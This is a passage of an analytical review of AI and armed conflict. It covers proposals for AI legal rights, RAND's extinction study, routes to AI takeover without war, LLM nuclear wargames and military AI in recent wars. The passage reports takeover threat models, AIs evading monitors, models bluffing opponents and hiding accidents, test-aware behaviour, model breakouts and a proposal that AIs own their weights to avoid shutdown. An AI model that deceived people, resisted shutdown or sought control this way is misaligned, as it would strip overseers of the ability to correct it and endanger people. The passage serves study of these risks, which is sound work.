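
The remedy defended in most detail is trade. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They reject a simple right not to be shut down, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI became more powerful. A contract leaves both parties better off. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and the prospect of many more such deals would give each side a reason to keep the other able to trade.

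Critics worry that legal rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts already balance conflicting rights and could do the same for AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computers it needs. It considers whether an AI might use that protection to prepare a takeover quietly, and relies on other superintelligent systems to enforce the rules against it. People would then depend on the enforcers' goals instead, which is Mohseni's objection to enforcers in general.

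Mohseni's model also shows when trade would stop protecting people. Suppose AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive, so that people need only a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that a quarter is also enough to keep them working. An AI that does not care about people will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation. It will therefore leave them a quarter if it would lose 40% of its output without them, but not if it would lose only 10%. In the second case, people could make up the difference with threats. If the AI would lose another 20% of its potential output by fighting them, their combined leverage would be 30%, which is more than the quarter they need. Trade is therefore most useful while AI still needs people, and Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs for this reason.

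### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), RAND researchers assumed an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

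The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways RAND researchers thought AI could cause a nuclear war. A government might build AI into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it might seize control of nuclear systems. The researchers found "no plausible way" from any of these to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. These reasons concern the effects of nuclear weapons, so they don't show that AI couldn't start a nuclear war.

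The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could fire nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres as well.

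The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But the researchers found it unclear how AI would be instrumental, and someone would have to hide enormous chemical production from international monitors.

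Vermeer's team concluded that in every scenario the AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Extinction is a very demanding test. A pathogen that killed 90% of humanity would not meet it, because about 800 million people would survive, yet it would cause more deaths than all the wars in history. The fourth requirement also matters much less for smaller disasters, because an AI could damage civilisation without outliving it. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), also objects that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three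 RAND chose. This does limit what the study can rule out, but the Observatory does not propose another method to examine.

### Whether such a conflict is near

The Federation of American Scientists describes two views of AI. In the first, AI is a powerful but "normal" technology that spreads through fallible institutions. In the second, current systems are early versions of an "autonomous power" that people may fail to control. People who hold the second view tend to think a human–AI conflict could come soon. They cite AI's fast gains in autonomy and hacking, its growing role in AI research, and the spread of robots and drones.

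AI systems can now complete longer tasks on their own. Citing figures that the evaluation group METR updated in March 2026, Salib and Goldstein wrote that the longest tasks AI could plan and carry out took people less than a day. By December, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a system can complete a long task without keeping a goal afterwards, and sceptics doubt that current systems have lasting goals of their own. Tests may not settle this, because the most advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues note.

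The breakouts of July and August 2026 showed that models could break into real computer systems, which weakens the objection that AI systems lack the hacking skill to fight humans. Rendall and colleagues cite such incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules in pursuit of reward. But the breakouts are poor evidence about military networks with no outside connection, because the models reached their targets through connected networks. Governments could also remove the protection this separation provides by putting AI agents inside military networks.

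Rendall and colleagues also argue that AI may already be in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. They quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If so, AI could become capable of planning a war much sooner than most governments expect. It would still need factories to make weapons, and Fearon's point about the thousands of steps between a design and a working force applies to an AI's army too.

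The best argument that a war is distant is that AI depends on people to keep it running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs one speaker's version of this argument. In this version, current and near-future AI cannot sustain or reproduce itself without human infrastructure, and superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can do so. A powerful AI would therefore still need people, and if it brought down civilisation, it would die out while some people survived. Drones have done little to change this so far, because people still build, arm and repair nearly all of them. The RAND researchers thought that an AI without human helpers would need robots capable of general work.

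This objection is strong against a war of extermination but weaker against coercion, since an AI that needs power-station workers has a reason to keep them alive and working. It also assumes that the AI calculates correctly and values its own survival. An AI that misjudged how long its data centres could run unattended might attack anyway, and lose. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has made the premises about AI skill much easier to accept, but the physical obstacles to an independent AI army remain large, and it is still doubtful whether AI systems have lasting goals.

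### Takeover without war

An AI could gain control of a society without fighting for it. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The comparison is limited because the Germans already had an army in the country to occupy it and enforce the surrender. But it shows why the number of people an AI could kill is a poor measure of its chance of taking control.

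Persuasion might make even a small amount of violence unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could talk people into leaving it switched on. They also cite the philosopher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. In that case states might do the fighting. The Existential Risk Observatory says an AI could steal money from banks and hire people to do what it cannot. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Winning an argument is much easier than persuading an army to give up control of its weapons, but an AI could try to persuade thousands of officials at once.

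Control could also pass to AI gradually, without any plan to take it, through steps that might each be legal and popular. A finance ministry might let AI draft its budget, then let it approve routine spending, and eventually let it run the whole process because officials could no longer check the figures. Mohseni cites an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that states and economies have served people partly because they needed people's labour and thinking. If AI supplied both, governments and companies would have less reason to respond to what the public wants.

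Competition could advance this process even if most AI systems cared about people. In Mohseni's model, systems that keep more resources multiply faster. Suppose considerate systems leave 20% of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the selfish systems and confiscate half of their resources, selfish systems lose 15% on average. That is less than the considerate ones give away, so the selfish systems spread. To stop them, the monitors would have to catch more than 40% or confiscate more from those they catch.

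People might then lose out under an agreement they had accepted freely. Bargaining guarantees a weak party only what it would have if the talks failed, and a powerful AI could reduce that to very little by outbidding people for land and energy. Mohseni compares this to the fate of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. He accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching their resources. That might happen if its goals were limited, but an AI with an open-ended goal could use whatever it got.

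Armed conflict might still follow if people noticed a gradual takeover and tried to reverse it by force. They would be most likely to succeed early, while the AI still depended on them. But at that stage the systems would look useful and the danger speculative, so it would be hard to persuade a government to give up the benefits.

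## Experiments with language models and people in simulated crises

AI advice can contribute to a war only if it makes using force seem wise and the people who receive it listen. Because nobody can run an experiment in a real nuclear crisis, researchers let language models lead imaginary countries, ask the models for recommendations in written scenarios, and test whether people accept AI advice on military tasks.

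Much of the later work on models starts from two studies published in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. AI companies have since replaced the models used in both studies several times.

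### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) argues that short, simple tests like these cannot show how models behave once they have reputations to protect and opponents to learn about. So he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in longer games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

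On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice first.

The list of 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, but the models saw only the descriptions. He assigned 125 to announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 to a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, 850 to a threat to destroy major cities, and 1,000 to all-out nuclear war.

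The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead ended the game. A side that fired a tactical nuclear weapon (450) therefore gained ground against one that launched a conventional assault (80). Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a model whose threats were failing had a reason to use one.

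Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model took an action of 125 or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1,000 | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
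| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

The percentages for reaching each level are shares of the 14 sides that each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Claude's 86% is 12 of 14. The win rates exclude the games that models played against themselves. Payne describes any action of 450 or above as tactical nuclear use.

GPT-5.2's play differed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, its median peak action was 175 on the escalation scale, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. In its reasoning, nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic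 defeat", so it fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

Payne thinks the model behaved this way because OpenAI trained it on human ratings that favour cautious answers, which gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit. He accepts that he cannot prove this from outside the company. If he is right, a safety test without time pressure could make a model look much more restrained than it would be in a crisis.

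However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, intelligence agencies warned of an imminent nuclear attack and the instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government, and the instructions said that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines had lower stakes and concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when he did not enforce a deadline. That would support his explanation, but his list of the nine games without deadlines does not include that scenario.

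No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list in any game, even though some were symbolic. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring could be a simpler explanation for at least part of it. A model that made a concession lost territory because the gap between its number and its opponent's widened, and no ending counted as a win for both sides.

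Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, most of which were signals or threats. They did so after 4 of the 28 moves of 450 or above, according to Payne's appendix.

The models also misled each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

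The models' actions reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice for GPT-5.2 and once for Gemini. In his main text, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and that accidents raised both to all-out war (1,000). In several footnotes, he writes instead that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text is more likely to be right. It fits the accident rule, because 950 is one step below all-out war and 725 is three steps below. GPT-5.2 also explained the 725 move as strikes on military targets only. Gemini therefore seems to be the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

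### What the 95% figure means

Most readers learned of Payne's work through one figure, 95%, which has been reported for both the use and the threat of nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that they threatened nuclear strikes in 95%. Payne gives 95% for both. At least one side took an action of 450 or above in 20 of the 21 games, and both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

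Even so, the claim about use is probably too strong. Two of the six actions at 450 or above are threats against cities, so Payne's count of "use" seems to include models that threatened a city but fired nothing.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, raises two further problems. The accidents only pushed actions upwards, and Payne's totals include the resulting actions. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, so they could have affected several of the percentages. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model took actions of 450 or above on at most 11% of its moves. The 95% figure is much higher because it counts a game as nuclear if either side crossed the nuclear threshold even once.

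### A benchmark of single recommendations

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models on 151 scenarios instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation in a crisis. The others were about arms control, whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and how strongly it should act against another state's nuclear programme.

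In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state on whether to avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten a nuclear strike or use nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries in the same situation and sometimes added pressure, such as a warning that the state's survival was at stake. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options shuffled each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

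The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers. The share was lowest for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and highest for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often (1.9%), but it also most often recommended no escalation (58%).

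The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. On average, models gave nuclear answers about 10% of the time when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea. The sentences that added pressure raised the share by at most 8 percentage points, for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, for example, appeared in some models' answers. But an analyst who asked a model what North Korea might do could get a more alarming answer partly because of the country's name.

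The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This doesn't mean the models chose at random, because even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs on only about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). More seriously, on 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once would not see.

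A model's record on escalation also poorly predicted its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

### Why the results differ so much

The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues report the share of individual answers, while the 95% figure is a share of whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it, and with a 10% chance, 96% would. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, because one side's escalation provokes the other's, but the calculation shows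 how a modest rate per decision can become a very high rate per game.

The rate per decision was still higher in Payne's games. His models played against an opponent that retaliated, remembered earlier deceptions and could win outright, whereas the benchmark's models gave a single recommendation with no score and never saw the consequences.

Models asked for a single decision do not always show restraint, however. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for one decision as advisers to a fictional country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for resources. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds, so every model faced the same history. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, its leaders expected to win, and a launch would guarantee victory with no possibility of retaliation. Five of the nine models launched in 68% to 100% of runs, even when Alpha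 was sure to win without a launch.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. In Payne's tournament, it reached 450 or above in one of the six sides it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. These results are too far apart for a single figure to describe how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons. Its choices evidently depend a great deal on the instructions and rewards.

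League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends most on the goals of the game. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. When the players set their own aims, they ended the crisis peacefully, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move instead of picking from a list, so the goal may not be the only reason the first two games ended peacefully. They propose running one model a few hundred times, varying separately the goals and whether players write their own moves or pick from a list.

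Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training data could explain why models so readily recommend nuclear threats. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings whose records no model has read. But training data cannot explain why the same model launches in nearly every run of one experiment and almost never in another, since its training was the same in both.

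Still, the set-up does not explain everything, because different models behave differently in the same scenario. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did. Language can also matter. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. A government that tested a model only in English could therefore misjudge the advice its allies or rivals were getting from the same model in other languages.

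### What the tests leave out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, so the experiments with models matter mainly as evidence about the advice officials might receive. But neither a long game nor a multiple-choice test closely resembles the way a ministry would use AI. An official might use a system with its own instructions, documents and software tools to summarise intelligence reports or list the risks of a blockade. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the basic model and needs separate testing.

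The lists also offer fewer options than a government has. Jensen and colleagues did not let the models send the enemy a private message, call allies or request more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, so the missing choices probably did not distort the results badly.

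Presenting the decision as a game may have a larger effect. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he described the task as an academic board game, and all nine took part. A model that treats nuclear war as a move in a game might be more cautious if it believed the war was real. But a user could also describe a real crisis as an exercise, which might make the model less cautious.

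Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players, but people have also launched nuclear attacks in wargames. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a wargame in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command and control. In one version, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. A nuclear strike in a simulation is therefore not by itself a sign of recklessness peculiar to machines. The percentages cannot show whether models or people are more aggressive, because those groups faced a different crisis from Payne's models.

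Running more games would not show how closely simulations match reality. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives a precise but wrong weight however often someone uses it. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no real case to check the simulations against.

Panda and Reddie conclude that researchers can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how people would conduct a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson accept that distinction but expect teams of people and AI to make future decisions, so researchers studying crises would also need to understand how models behave. That is a good reason to study models, but a game without people cannot show whether a president would take a model's advice.

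### People who receive AI advice

Erskine and Miller expect automation bias to make leaders too willing to accept AI output. In the largest experiment on this question in a national-security setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, using a much simpler task than a decision for war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future leaders (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

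Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right. Each person completed five practice rounds and then ten more.

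The 9,000 participants were especially likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Automation bias also varied with people's background in AI. Kahn and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

To see whether future officers behave differently, Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the civilians. The rates were 14% against 23% in the paper's summary statistics and 6.5% against 11.6% in its main comparison.

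The cadets responded more to the adviser's reputation than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. The rates for advice from an AI (6.5%) and from a person (6.1%) were almost the same. Kahn and colleagues consider the stronger response to the tested adviser a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the researchers decided at random which suggestions were right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. A supplier's assurances could therefore persuade officers to follow an unreliable system.

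The civilians gave up their own answer for a wrong one from the AI in 9% of 1,592 trials when they could have checked the aircraft themselves. This is the clearest measure of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets were less prone to such errors and suggest that military education and experience with AI may help.

Skill at the task could also explain the cadets' advantage. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who know the answer. The surveys were also three years apart, and popular AI chatbots appeared in between. The results are therefore weaker evidence that officers resist automation bias than that people rely less on advice when they are good at a task.

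Few leaders have practised judging whether a neighbour is about to invade, so they will often be closer to the civilians' position than the cadets'. But they will usually have more than ten seconds and can ask several advisers. Better AI would not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A system that had been right about a hundred troop movements could therefore be especially dangerous when it was wrong about the next one.

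None of these experiments measures how often officials follow escalatory advice from a language model during a simulated crisis. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models interact in more realistic settings. Researchers know something about the advice models give and how cadets identify aircraft, but without such research they cannot use these findings to estimate how likely AI advice is to lead to war.

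### Threats that a machine would carry out

What one government believes about another's AI systems could also affect a crisis. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Thomas Schelling compared such crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that only he can prevent a crash by swerving. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government could do something similar by letting a computer launch its nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed a stated line.

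The Soviet Union came close to building such a system during the Cold War. Once Soviet leaders had switched on the "Dead Hand" system, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final choice.

To test whether automation makes threats more believable, Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, against certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either an ambiguous warning that did not explicitly mention nuclear use or an explicit nuclear threat. In the explicit versions,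 either an automated system or people would launch the weapons.

Explicit nuclear threats were more effective than ambiguous ones. They made participants think nuclear use was more likely if NATO crossed the line, and made them more willing to give in. The effect of automation was less certain. All three samples gave some evidence that an automated threat was more credible or more effective than an explicit threat without automation, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". It suggests that automation can help a government coerce its rivals in some circumstances, but not that it reliably does.

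Automated threats could also harm the country that made them. Compared with an ambiguous warning, they made members of the public see Russia as more threatening, favour higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. The public also thought an accidental launch was more likely with an automated threat than with a non-automated one. Members of parliament did not rate the two significantly differently. If governments also see no added risk of an accident, they may underestimate the danger of such a system when deciding whether to build one or how to respond to a rival's.

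The experiment measured how people reacted to a written description, but a real government would have to convince its enemy that the system existed and would work. This could be difficult because the enemy would suspect that someone could still switch it off. Removing the off switch would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the last chance to stop a launch after a false alarm.

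## What military AI does in the field and what people still decide

Three recent wars provide some evidence of how armed forces use AI, which experiments cannot show. In Gaza, Israeli software proposed people and buildings to attack. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to find targets and plan strikes. Russia and Ukraine both have drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots.

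People still make decisions in all three wars, but their role ranges from studying a single target for an hour to launching a drone that will pick its own target.

| Function | What the machine does | What a person decides | Time for that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and ranking targets | Finds possible targets in images, signals or personal data and ranks them | Whether to strike | About 20 seconds in some Israeli cases; unknown for Iran |
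| Guiding a drone after the radio link fails | Keeps the drone on a target or, in some models, picks one | Where to send the drone and usually what to hit | Until the link fails |
| Coordinating a swarm | Divides tasks among the drones | The mission and the area | Mostly before launch |
| Air and missile defence | Tracks incoming missiles and, in automatic mode, fires at them | When to switch on automatic mode | Seconds once a missile appears |
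| Cyber operations | Looks for weaknesses and breaks in | The victim and perhaps a few major steps | Rarely public |
| Planning with language models | Summarises reports, drafts plans and compares options | Which plan to adopt | Minutes to days |

The evidence for these uses is uneven. Armed forces keep most details secret, manufacturers have products to sell, and officers who describe problems often speak anonymously.

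### Finding and ranking targets

The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army used two decision-support systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposed physical targets such as buildings. Lavender proposed people, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as possible junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, analysts reviewed each proposal and a more senior intelligence officer then confirmed the strike. But some of those involved described themselves as rubber stamps who spent about 20 seconds on a target, often checking only that it was a man.

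At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. That is not much longer than the 7 or 10 seconds participants had to identify an aircraft in Kahn and colleagues' experiment on automation bias. However, the officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. The reports are good evidence that some officers barely checked their targets, but weaker evidence of how the whole army worked.

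The American system used in the Iran war is better documented publicly. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, searches satellite images and radar data for possible targets and shows them on a shared map. It also recommends targets and ranks courses of action, and an officer then decides whether to authorise a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had reduced "processes that used to take hours and sometimes days" to seconds. He spoke on the record, but he was describing his own command's success, and he did not say in that remark how long officers spent approving strikes.

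Vision of Humanity reports that American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the news agency AFP that they attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). These rates don't rule out careful thought, because many teams work at once and staffs prepare target lists before a war begins. If 50 teams shared 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each team would have 72 minutes per target. Vision of Humanity's conclusion that people approved most targeting decisions rather than originating them is plausible, but the number of strikes doesn't prove it.

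Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked AFP what kind of supervision would ensure that an operator exercises real judgement. An officer needs enough time, and also evidence that did not come from the software. If Maven has marked a school as a missile store, an officer may study the map for an hour and still have no independent way to discover the error.

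In both wars, governments had already decided to fight, so the targeting systems are evidence of how AI can increase the pace and scale of a war, but only indirect evidence of how it might influence a decision to start one.

### Drones and swarms in Ukraine

Scharre said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that most of the drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled. The two armies jam each other's radio signals, which gives them a strong reason to put more of the guidance on the drone itself.

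A drone can use software to attack a tank in two ways that look similar from the ground. A pilot might select the tank on a screen, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the link. The Pentagon would call this drone semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Or the drone might search a field by itself and attack the first tank it recognises, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The last human decision may then be to launch it.

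Ukraine's Saker Scout drone appears capable of the second kind of attack. According to Vision of Humanity, it can recognise 64 categories of Russian military equipment and strike after losing its radio or satellite-navigation signal. The number of categories is weak evidence of reliability, since a drone might recognise a clean tank in a test and miss one under a net. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, made the more modest claim that the country had "partially implemented" autonomy in some devices.

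Russia's V2U drone carries a small Nvidia computer and can reportedly identify targets without a link to an operator once it is airborne. Vision of Humanity thinks Russia has probably put a fully autonomous combat drone into service, and mentions a report that seven V2Us left their planned mission in May 2025 and attacked together. AFP found that autonomous weapons were not yet widely used in November 2026, although analysts said Russia had used them in Ukraine and the United States against Iran.

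The number of drones is much better documented than their autonomy. Ukraine could reportedly build nearly five million in 2025. Drone strike events worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, and about four in five of those since 2018 were part of the war between Russia and Ukraine. These figures include drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so they indicate how many weapons might gain autonomy through better software rather than how many already have it. Ukraine has also captured an enemy position using only robots, but people can drive such robots remotely.

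In a *swarm*, drones share information and divide tasks among themselves. One might search for a radar while two others attack it, and if the enemy shoots down the searcher, another takes its place. Vision of Humanity reports that swarms in combat range from several drones to several dozen, while in demonstrations one soldier has directed more than 200. If 200 drones struck within a minute, the soldier would have 0.3 seconds per drone, too little to supervise each attack, and could realistically choose only the mission, the area and the types of target.

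Scharre expects armies to face growing pressure to let machines make decisions, even bad ones. He quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made poor decisions quickly. The war in Ukraine suggests that jamming creates similar pressure, because a drone that can attack on its own remains useful after its pilot loses contact with it, even if it is no faster and decides no better than the pilot.

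### Air and missile defence

The oldest and best-documented autonomous weapons defend ships and bases. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft when people would react too slowly. On an American warship, the crew can turn on an automatic mode in which the system detects threats and fires without needing approval each time. The crew might turn it on hours before an attack and then have only seconds to intervene once a missile appears.

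Scharre says armed forces have rarely used these automatic modes in combat, so they have less experience with them than decades of ownership would suggest. There have been accidents, including attacks by American Patriot batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003. But the systems do a narrow job, usually stopping objects approaching the ship or base they protect.

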